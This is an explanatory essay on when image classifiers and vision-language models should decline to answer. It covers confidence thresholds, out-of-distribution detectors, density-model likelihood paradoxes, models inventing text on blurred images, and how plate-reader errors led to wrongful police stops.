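A vehicle classifier tested outdoors gives a more favourable result. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) describes a system that sorts vehicles overtaking cyclists into six types and returns "unknown" when the top softmax share is below 0.60. Padmanaban and Feng tested it on 3,805 vehicles filmed on one street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then, without changing it, on 311 vehicles filmed elsewhere from a bicycle. Refusals on minivans rose from 2.4% to 25.0%. They take this as a sign that the threshold was working as intended, so that the system refused uncertain cases instead of mislabelling them.

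The system refused to label 3 of 126 minivans in Ann Arbor and 4 of 16 elsewhere. With only 16 vehicles, the true refusal rate in the new conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. Wrong labels also became more common. The system mislabelled 8 of the 126 minivans in Ann Arbor and 3 of the 16 elsewhere, and the proportion of passenger cars it called SUVs rose from 3% to 8%.

Across all six types, the published counts give the following totals.

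| | Ann Arbor | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,805 | 311 |
| Declined | 118 (3.1%) | 18 (5.8%) |
| Wrong among those answered | 116 of 3,687 (3.1%) | 17 of 293 (5.8%) |

Refusals almost doubled in the new conditions, so confidence did fall. But the error rate among the answers almost doubled too, so someone relying on the Ann Arbor figure would have expected too few errors. That figure may itself be too optimistic, because some training images came from footage of the same street. The new images still showed ordinary vehicles in daylight traffic, a much milder change than an image covered in cloud.

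### Vision-language models and illegible text

Until recently, reading a house number required a system built for that purpose. General vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply in text, can now do it too. They write their reply one fragment at a time, using softmax to choose each fragment from a long list. The list contains every fragment needed to write "I can't read this", so these models can decline without a special output.

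The training domain of such a model has no clear boundary. Developers train it on enormous collections of images and text, and users usually cannot find out whether those collections include a particular typeface, script or kind of sign. Researchers therefore tend to test these models by removing evidence from the input and checking whether confidence falls and whether the model declines to answer.

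In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and had it state its confidence in each answer. Ortiz first supplied 15 to 18 frames from each video, then only six. The median confidence was 0.9 both times, and the average fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know".

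Ortiz's figures also support a milder reading. Cutting the frames to a third raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the drop of about three points in average confidence was close to what a well-calibrated model should show. With a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among the questions the model answered stayed at about 9%. His own example of overconfidence is a question about two dogs, which the model answered correctly with 100% confidence when it had all the frames and wrongly with 70% confidence when it had six. The 0.71 threshold would have rejected the wrong answer.

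A separate run, in which he measured confidence using the softmax probabilities of the five options, gives stronger evidence for his conclusion. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the top option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

Blurred text is a more direct test, because at some point the picture no longer contains the answer. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) asked volunteers to film printed text, mostly on food packets, books and papers, while walking backwards. The first frame showed what the text said, and the text got smaller in later frames. Tang and Shin gave the frames to 20 commercially hosted models and told them to write out the text, or to output nothing if none was legible.

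The models rarely returned nothing. On frames where the text was no more than 20 pixels high, GPT-5 did so 14.5% of the time, the highest rate of the 20 models. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so 7.4% of the time. Some of these frames were legible, so a low rate is not necessarily a fault, but many of the transcriptions contained words that were not there. Of the words GPT-5 wrote for these frames, 6.3% did not appear in the true text, the lowest share among the hosted models. The next lowest were 11.5% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

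These percentages are upper limits on invention, since they include simple misreadings such as one wrong letter in a word. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the first draft of the correct transcriptions. Human checkers left about four-fifths of the video drafts unchanged, so a mistake they missed could count in GPT-5's favour. Each model had one attempt. Tang and Shin note that models do substantially better when they can examine an image step by step, which takes one to seven minutes per image.

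Refusals are more common in *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026), which tests three commercial models on text that people can read but models often cannot. The paper sorts the models' failures by type. In the table, a wrong reading is a transcription that received no credit for similarity to the true text.

| Model | Failures | Wrong reading | Blank or "cannot read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-astra | 947 | 365 (39%) | 580 (61%) |
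| Claude | 744 | 307 (41%) | 437 (59%) |
| Gemini | 816 | 371 (45%) | 445 (55%) |

Two GPT-astra failures fit neither column. Each model declined to answer in more than half of the cases it could not read and gave a wrong reading in about two out of five. But this balance depended heavily on how the image was presented. When the researchers shrank each image to 40 by 40 pixels, Gemini's failures fell to 350, perhaps because shrinking has an effect similar to squinting, but 329 of those failures were wrong readings. Claude's wrong readings doubled to 607, while GPT-astra's fell to 223.

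Unfamiliar scripts can produce even more false readings. In *Learning to Read Braille* (2026), most of the general models tested made large errors on 155 to 211 of 215 images of basic Braille. Many of these errors were fluent text that a person who cannot read Braille could not recognize as wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol was an exception and returned nothing for 30 of the images.

Vision-language models can make fluent errors because they combine what is in the picture with what usually appears in text. Tang and Shin point out that "Nutrition Facts" is almost always followed by "Calories", so a model can fill in the second phrase even when it is too blurred to read. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering characters in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. The transcriptions from all five vision-language models differed more from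 the altered pages than those from either of two traditional text-recognition systems. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), benchmarks made up mostly of clean modern documents can hide the problem, because guessing from context improves scores on such documents.

House numbers and number plates offer little context of this kind, since nothing in "17" suggests that the next digit is a 5. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that models could read meaningful words in street scenes but failed when meaningless strings replaced them. Most number plates are meaningless strings. *LP-LLM* (2026) reports that general models often give unstable results on blurred plates. A fluent model might therefore be more likely than a specialized plate reader to turn KN19 TER into KNITTER, the reverse of the mistake in Bath.

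### Instructions and penalties for guessing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to decline when it is unsure. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, by adding an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. On OCRBench v2, a large collection of questions about text in images, Qwen's answers earned only about 42% of the available credit, yet the published figures imply that it never declined. Gemma declined about 6% of the questions and was nearly always right to, but it answered many others that it should have declined.

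Other methods worked better on the same models. One was to ask each question five times and decline if the answers differed too much. Another was to train a small program, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal calculations. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the system answered when it was right or declined when it was wrong. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen made the correct decision 43% of the time with the instruction, 65% with repeated answers and 75% with the best kind of probe. For comparison, a system that declined every question on OCRBench v2 would have made the correct decision about 58% of the time.

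The probes also lost accuracy outside their training domain. When Yao and colleagues trained the best kind of probe on one benchmark and tested it on the others, its average for Qwen fell to between 54% and 67%, depending on the training benchmark. Repeated answers did better, at 63% to 68%.

A scoring rule can also discourage guessing, if it makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses w points. By Chow's rule, answering then pays only when the probability p of being right meets the condition

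p > w ÷ (1 + w).

When the penalty w for a wrong answer is 0, as in an ordinary accuracy test, a classifier does best by always guessing. When w is 1, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above 50%. A map-maker might want a threshold of 98%, which requires a penalty of 49 points.

Yao and colleagues used a penalty of 1 to grade their methods. On OCRBench v2, Qwen with the instruction to decline averaged −0.16 points per question, so declining every question would have scored better. Using repeated answers raised the average to 0.12, and the best probe raised it to 0.23. The models did not learn from this score, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have changed their behaviour.

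Many tests of text recognition penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one. One common measure, the character error rate, divides the number of corrections needed by the length of the true text. For a seven-character plate, a blank reply needs seven insertions and a seven-character reply with every character wrong needs seven substitutions, so both have an error rate of 1. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* (2026), a study of older models on Nigerian plates, counts every reading with an error rate of 1 or more as a complete failure. By that count, a developer gains nothing by making a model decline, although a false plate number could send a fine to the wrong person and a blank could not.

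Training with a suitable reward may work better than instructions. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes a test made from identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated damage, and labels that show which parts of the text are still readable. The researchers used a new reward to train a version of Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion weights to rely only on the readable parts. Its accuracy, counting only answers free of invented text, was about 28 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4o, and its performance on standard tasks did not drop significantly. However, these are two different models, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reward.

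Rewarding a model for reading more text does not necessarily make it invent less. Tang and Shin trained two small models on their blurred videos, with a reward based on how many words matched the true text. Wrong words lowered the reward, but a blank reply earned nothing, so a guess with even one correct word scored higher than declining. The larger model's share of words read correctly rose from 61% to 70%, and it got stuck repeating itself less often. But when the text was 20 pixels high or less, the proportion of unsupported words in its replies without such repetition went from 21.4% to 24.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Tang and Shin acknowledge that the training labels may have encouraged guessing, because each label applied to a whole video and the model could be rewarded for words that were no longer visible in the frame.

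## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Engineers can add a detector, a separate check that scores how unfamiliar each input is, instead of relying on the classifier's confidence. If the score is above a threshold, the system abstains, whatever the classifier's answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The main difficulty is that engineers usually have plenty of familiar examples but no representative sample of everything else that might arrive.

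### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of out-of-domain inputs the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly declines. The area equals the chance that a random out-of-domain input gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one.

Suppose three house numbers have strangeness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two doorbells have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The doorbell at 0.9 scores higher than all three house numbers, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. The doorbell therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

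AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the threshold or on how common out-of-domain inputs are. But an operator has to choose a threshold and handle whatever mix of inputs arrives. Many papers therefore also report the figure that Hein and colleagues used, the share of out-of-domain inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Suppose that share is 17%, and ten of 1,000 photographs show no house number. The detector declines about eight of those ten, but also about 50 of the 990 photographs that do show one, so roughly six in seven of its refusals are false alarms.

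### Softmax shares and distances

The simplest detector looks at the classifier's highest softmax probability and treats an input as more unfamiliar the lower that probability is. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this on a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Images shown | Average highest share | AUROC |
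|---|---|---|
| Other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| Black-and-white photographs of animals and vehicles | 87% | 0.95 |
| Random noise (normally distributed) | 91% | 0.90 |
| Typeface characters | 92% | 0.85 |

The classifier was highly confident on all of these images, so anyone who read the shares as probabilities would have trusted its answers. The AUROC is still fairly high because most real digits had even higher shares. As with the risk-coverage curve, the score works better as a ranking than as a probability.

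The ranking gets worse as the unfamiliar inputs become more like the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a program on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word's part of speech. On text from weblogs, it gave its top label an average probability of 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

Another kind of detector uses an earlier stage of the calculation. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the class scores from them. Images of the same class usually have similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of every class is probably unusual.

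The best-known detector of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, a method that Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. An engineer runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class c to find its centre, μ_c. The engineer also calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary around their centres and how they vary together. For a new image with features z, the squared distance to each class is

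d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the strangeness score is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a difference count for more in a feature that normally varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 5 away from the centre adds 25 to the squared distance in the first case and only 0.25 in the second.

Unlike softmax shares, the distances do not have to add up to a fixed total. A doorbell can be far from all ten digits at once, so the method does not require one of them to be right.

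### Training on out-of-domain examples

Designers can also collect out-of-domain images and use them in training. In outlier exposure, the classifier learns to spread its softmax shares evenly on these images, so a digit classifier should give each digit 0.1. Training minimizes

penalty on familiar images + α × penalty for uneven shares on the added images,

where α sets how much the added images count. Hein and colleagues' training on noise, described earlier, is similar.

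Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested outlier exposure on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most collections of new objects, but not for handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the photographs added in training. The method also lowered the classifier's accuracy on its own ten classes by more than 10% when their appearance changed. A house-number reader trained this way might decline more images of doorbells but also misread more wrought-iron numbers.

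Another option is an abstention class, the extra "none" answer described earlier. Li and colleagues trace this use of an extra class to Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues, who proposed it as a simple baseline.

Li and colleagues tested how far an extra "none of these" class generalizes beyond its training examples. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

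Standard tests can hide this problem because researchers often fit a detector on some images from an out-of-domain collection and test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared that procedure with a stricter one, in which the detector is fitted without any images from the test collection. The table gives the average AUROC for a simple detector fitted to a network's features and for a distance-based score that needs no out-of-domain examples.

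| Detector and test | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Fitted detector, same collection | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted detector, unseen collection | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappears. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse on unseen collections than the score that used no out-of-domain images. The detector had mostly learned to recognize particular collections. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when researchers used a designated collection to choose only one number in the detector's formula.

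### Density models

A density model learns what familiar inputs look like without using their labels. It assigns each possible image a likelihood, and training raises the likelihood of the training images. Because the total probability over all images must equal one, raising the likelihood of some images lowers it for others. A classifier could therefore decline any image with a low likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure of this plan. A density model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to the Street View house numbers in SVHN than to the kind of photograph it had trained on.

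Likelihoods here are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The likelihood of a typical house number image was therefore about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

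Two other types of density model gave the same result, and averaging the likelihoods from five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. But the effect does not work in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. A density model might therefore help a house-number classifier reject pictures of dogs, though perhaps not a photograph of a blank wall.

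Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average colours, but the house numbers vary less around that average, so they lie in the middle of the range covered by the photographs, where the density is high. As this explanation predicts, making a picture greyer raised its likelihood. The mathematical argument is approximate and covers only a simplified version of the model.

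A model that assigns such high density to house numbers never generates one, partly because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) uses the example of a bell curve in d dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little space near it that almost every random sample lies about √d standard deviations away. With 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55. The paper therefore proposes testing whether an input is typical of the model's samples, instead of whether its density is high.

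Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, apply similar reasoning to simple images, which can vary in fewer ways than complex ones. They start with a model of two clusters of points in three-dimensional space, a thin disc of familiar points and a thin rod of unfamiliar ones. If both have a standard deviation of 1 in their wide directions and 0.0001 in their thin ones, and a point has only a 0.001 probability of coming from the rod, the density at the rod's centre is still ten times that at the disc's centre, because the rod is thin in one more direction. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it spreads in enough directions. Their method matched or outperformed the best of the other methods that used the same models.

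*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) suggests why the dense regions contain house numbers in particular. The team studied models that learn partly by predicting some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, in house numbers as much as in photographs of dogs. A model trained only on clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well, because it had learned how pixels relate to their neighbours rather than what the pictures showed. Detection improved when the team trained such models on features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels.

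These explanations are largely compatible, but researchers have not settled how much each contributes. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the anomaly mainly to how models are optimized, and finds it less severe in some newer designs. Another proposal is that simple images always get higher likelihoods, but *Resultant* (2024) points out that this cannot explain failures where familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex.

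*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each input with stored familiar examples and applies more distortion to inputs that resemble them less. This restores the expected order, in which the density model assigns higher likelihood to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. The method works even when the density model receives only meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored examples accounts for much of the method's success.

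Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x came from elsewhere are proportional to

p(x | elsewhere) ÷ p(x | training domain).

A density model estimates only the denominator of this ratio. In one example, each input is a single number. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers ranks inputs as stranger the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger numbers as stranger and gets about 0.92. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2, the perfect model would still get 0.86 but the wrong one only 0.08. The best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar numbers lie, which can't be learned from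 the familiar ones.

Density models can still be the better choice in practice. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared detectors on recordings of brain activity. Generative methods, which include density models, did substantially better than classifier-based methods, and only the generative methods protected against failures by flagging unfamiliar recordings.

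### The argument that classifiers lack the information

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built on a classifier's features or softmax probabilities. They argue that these methods have a flaw that a better formula cannot fix.

They argue that a classifier has to learn only the features that separate its own classes, as the doorbell example illustrated earlier. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one, even if a person would never confuse them. If it does, its distance from the class centres will be small, and its softmax shares will look normal because the network calculates them from the same features.

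Softmax shares measure only doubt about which known class is right. A classifier that applies a threshold to them can therefore decline a familiar input that is ambiguous and accept an unfamiliar one that clearly resembles a single class.

To test the argument about features, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Training had not required the network to tell them apart. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, with class probabilities that looked the same as those for real trucks.

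Many photographs in ImageNet are ambiguous because they show objects from more than one class. Networks are often unsure how to label them, even though the photographs come from the same collection as the training images. When Li and colleagues tested how well methods based on class scores could distinguish these familiar but ambiguous photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

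The dog result might reflect training on only three classes, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network, they used labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates the two using the network's features. No real detector has such labels. The oracle still made mistakes on difficult datasets, and its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible error.

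That name is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss curved boundaries between two groups. But when Lee and Kang replaced a linear detector with a small neural network in their ImageNet tests, the AUROC rose only from 0.989 to 0.991, so curved boundaries may add little. Both figures are for collections seen in training.

The oracle also showed that ordinary detectors do not use all the information in their features. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle on the same features, partly because it includes many that do not help. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to identify those combinations, and the best combinations for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

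Collecting more data from the training domain does not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs either. Some methods estimate how uncertain a network is about its weights, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. With unlimited amounts of such data, the networks would all learn the same rule and the disagreement would disappear, so it could no longer reveal unfamiliar inputs.

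### How well detectors work in practice

The argument shows that detectors can fail, but not how often. An input that looks very different from the training examples usually differs in many features, including some that the classifier learned. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing 21 detectors with one accurate ImageNet classifier on each of several collections of images from outside its 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of these images that the best detector wrongly accepted when its threshold let through 95% of familiar images.

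| Collection | Accepted by mistake |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns that some detectors can struggle even with inputs that are extremely different from the training data.

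Fi-ImageNet-1k is difficult because a detector has to catch mistakes that people missed. All 655 images come from ImageNet, where human checkers had accepted each as a member of one of the 1,000 classes. One image, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish.

Other models show a similar gap between easy and hard cases. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that uses a vision-language model to decide whether an image belongs to one of CIFAR-100's classes. At the same 95% setting, it accepted 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60.1% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, which look similar to those in CIFAR-100. A plate reader can probably reject a photograph of a tree easily but may have trouble rejecting large capital letters on a woman's top.

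Vision-language models also offer a way to test whether the information is missing or merely hard to find. Such a model can measure how well an image matches a written label. A detector can compare the image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other things, and use

familiarity = match with known names ÷ (match with known names + match with other names),

where each match is a sum over all the names on a list. Without a list of other names, the best model that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. With about 19,600 names from a language model, which they had asked for close relatives of each known class, it accepted 51.3%. With the correct names of the objects in the test, it accepted only 6.0%.

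The model's features therefore contained enough information to identify most of these images as unfamiliar, but the detector needed some indication of what to look for. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' account of classifiers, because vision-language models learn from far more than 1,000 labels. It suggests that broad training can supply the missing information, as Li and colleagues also found, though a broadly trained detector still needs some indication of which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

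Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and reaches a similar conclusion. In 19 tests on images, documents and other text, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector built only from familiar examples did as well.

Balachandran also found that a bad test can make a detector look much worse than it is. On a collection of scanned documents, his detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but both the network and the detector had been trained on memos, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

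### Unfamiliar inputs that the classifier reads correctly

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could make a system worse. Suppose a classifier trained to read painted house numbers receives 100 photographs of wrought-iron ones and would read 90 of them correctly. If the detector rejects all 100, the system avoids ten errors but loses 90 right answers. By Chow's rule, declining them is worthwhile only if a refusal does less than a tenth as much harm as an error. The detector would also accept a painted number too blurred to read if the training set included blurred photographs.

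Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat predicting errors as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. For errors, AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified input has a higher confidence score than a misclassified one. Using the highest softmax share as the confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Both figures are for familiar inputs, and the tests under artificial cloud described earlier show how much worse confidence can become at finding errors when conditions change.

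Li and colleagues also distinguish the two goals. They note that engineers design networks to give the same answer when only an object's appearance changes, such as its position in the picture. A network that does this well will give little sign that the appearance has changed, but detecting the change will also be less necessary. For noisy photographs or images from a different hospital, they suggest that improving the classifier may be better than detecting the change.

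*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes a detector that uses a density model to estimate how likely an image and the classifier's answer are in combination. In principle, it could accept an unusual image with a plausible answer and reject an ordinary image with an implausible one. In one experiment, the researchers left trucks out of the training data and then tested the system on them. The classifier was rarely overconfident about the trucks. When it was, as with one truck in the published examples, the density model assigned the combination a much lower likelihood than it assigned to confident, correct answers.

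Predicting errors is most useful under covariate shift. When an input belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on, every answer is wrong, so predicting errors requires the same information as detecting that the input is unfamiliar. For example, if a classifier was trained on cats but not dogs, and its features do not distinguish the two, a program that uses only those features cannot predict that "cat" is the wrong answer for a dog.

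## Does "garbage in, garbage out" excuse a wrong answer?

When neither a confidence score nor a detector stops a wrong answer, a system's makers can still reply "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a computer given bad data returns bad results. By this reasoning, the trouble in Bath began when the camera captured a woman's top instead of a number plate.

The idea is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical calculating machines, recalled in his 1864 memoirs that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question. The modern phrase dates from the 1950s. A syndicated newspaper article introduced it to the wider public in November 1957. In it, William Mellin, a US Army specialist, explained that computers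 cannot think for themselves and that sloppy inputs inevitably produce wrong outputs. Writers usually credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an early IBM programmer.

Babbage's questioners were closer to a sensible question than he acknowledged. His memoirs also describe a planned machine that would check whether its attendant had supplied the right card from a table of logarithms. If the card was wrong, the machine would ring a loud bell and stop. It could not have calculated the right answer from the wrong card, but stopping would have prevented a wrong answer.

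Used as an excuse, the saying amounts to an argument:

1. An output can be no better than the information in the input.
2. An out-of-domain input lacks the information needed for a right answer.
3. A wrong output is therefore to be expected, and the fault lies with whoever supplied the input.

### What the input can supply

The claim that an output can be no better than its input is sound if it concerns recovering an answer. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the true house number, Y the photograph, and Z anything that a program computes from the photograph alone. Then

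I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. In words, no processing of a photograph can add information about the house number that the photograph did not already contain.

Suppose a van in a photo hides the second digit of a house number from 10 to 19, and all ten numbers are equally common. A program that sharpens the photo can draw a crisp 7, but the 7 will be right only one time in ten. A program that is also given the numbers of the neighbouring houses, 15 and 19, might correctly infer 17. This is consistent with "garbage in, garbage out" because the neighbours' numbers are additional input.

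The theorem limits what a program can infer about the house number, but the program can still report that the number can't be determined, because the van is plainly visible in the photograph. A program given that the ten endings are equally likely can calculate that its best guess has a 0.1 probability of being correct. By Chow's rule, it should then decline to answer unless declining does at least nine-tenths as much harm as an error.

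The second premise, that an out-of-domain input lacks the necessary information, confuses poor inputs with unfamiliar ones. A sharp photograph of a door with the word SEVENTEEN painted across it contains the house number, and anyone who reads English can see it, but a classifier trained only on digits hasn't learned to read it. A blurred photograph of an ordinary number 17 may be a familiar kind of input for the classifier but too unclear for anyone to read.

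In such cases the classifier may discard the information. The data-processing inequality also applies inside a neural network, where each stage receives only the previous stage's output. Li and colleagues' detector failed to pick out dogs in good photographs because the network's features had lost most of the information that distinguished them from cats.

The second premise fails in another way when none of the classifier's labels is right for the input. For example, a picture of a doorbell has enough information to show that it contains no house number.

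Even if the input was bad and bad input leads to wrong answers, it doesn't follow that the classifier's makers are not at fault. If they can expect wrong answers to a certain kind of input, they have a reason to guard against that input. An error that nobody could have foreseen is easier to excuse.

Blaming the supplier of a bad input also assumes that the supplier could have noticed the problem and the people running the system could not. This was roughly true in the case Babbage's questioners imagined, where one person chose the figures and waited for the result. But a roadside camera takes its own pictures, and the person harmed by a mistake may have supplied nothing.

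Sometimes the people running the system can easily notice the problem. In 2009, San Francisco police forced a woman named Denise Green to the ground at gunpoint after a plate reader misread her plate. According to the Independent Institute, they were looking for a gray GMC truck, and she was driving a burgundy Lexus. However bad the image of the plate was, the officers could see that her car didn't match the alert.

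### Three places for an error to enter

Bad data can enter a system through its input, the records it looks up, or its training labels. Each kind needs a different fix and can be noticed by different people.

Abstention best handles errors in the input at the time of use, such as mud on a plate. The evidence of the problem is in the image, so a confidence score or a detector has a chance of finding it. A person looking at the image can often find it too.

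The second place is the records. A police plate reader compares each plate with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find, and alerts an officer to any match. If the list is wrong, the officer will get a false alert that the car is wanted, even if the camera reads every character correctly and with justified confidence. In 2018, officers in Hercules, California, detained two brothers at gunpoint because nobody had updated the entry for a stolen rental car after it was recovered.

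That case appears in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a review of media reports and court records about fixed plate readers. The institute, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, found at least 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018. It attributes about a third to machine errors and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. Its list has since grown to 37 incidents, and nine of the descriptions mention a wrong or outdated entry, not counting the Range Rover stops described below. These proportions are only a rough guide, because cases that reach newspapers and courts are not a representative sample, but they suggest that many of the mistakes would remain even with better character recognition.

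Errors in training labels can do less damage than the saying implies. Suppose people labelling photographs of digits randomly mark a tenth of the 7s as 1s. With enough examples, the classifier minimizes its average training penalty by giving a clear 7 a probability of 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1". Its top answer is still 7, so it can read every clear 7 correctly even though a tenth of the 7s it learned from were mislabelled. The main damage is to its confidence, because a threshold of 0.95 would now reject all those correct answers.

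Consistent mistakes are much worse. If the labellers mark every wrought-iron 7 as a 1, the classifier learns to call it a 1 with high confidence, and no threshold will catch the error. A test will not reveal it either if the same people labelled the test images, because the wrong answers will match the wrong labels. Only someone who compares the labels with the pictures can find the problem, and normally neither the owner of the house nor the user of the map can do that. Training data without such mistakes can still fail to show a classifier the intended relationship.

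### The Range Rover stops of 2026

Feder (2026) writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that he took a Range Rover, lent to him by its manufacturer, to a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. Four police cars boxed him in, and officers with their hands on their guns ordered him and his wife out. Cameras in Flock Safety's national network of license plate readers had been alerting the police to the car for days.

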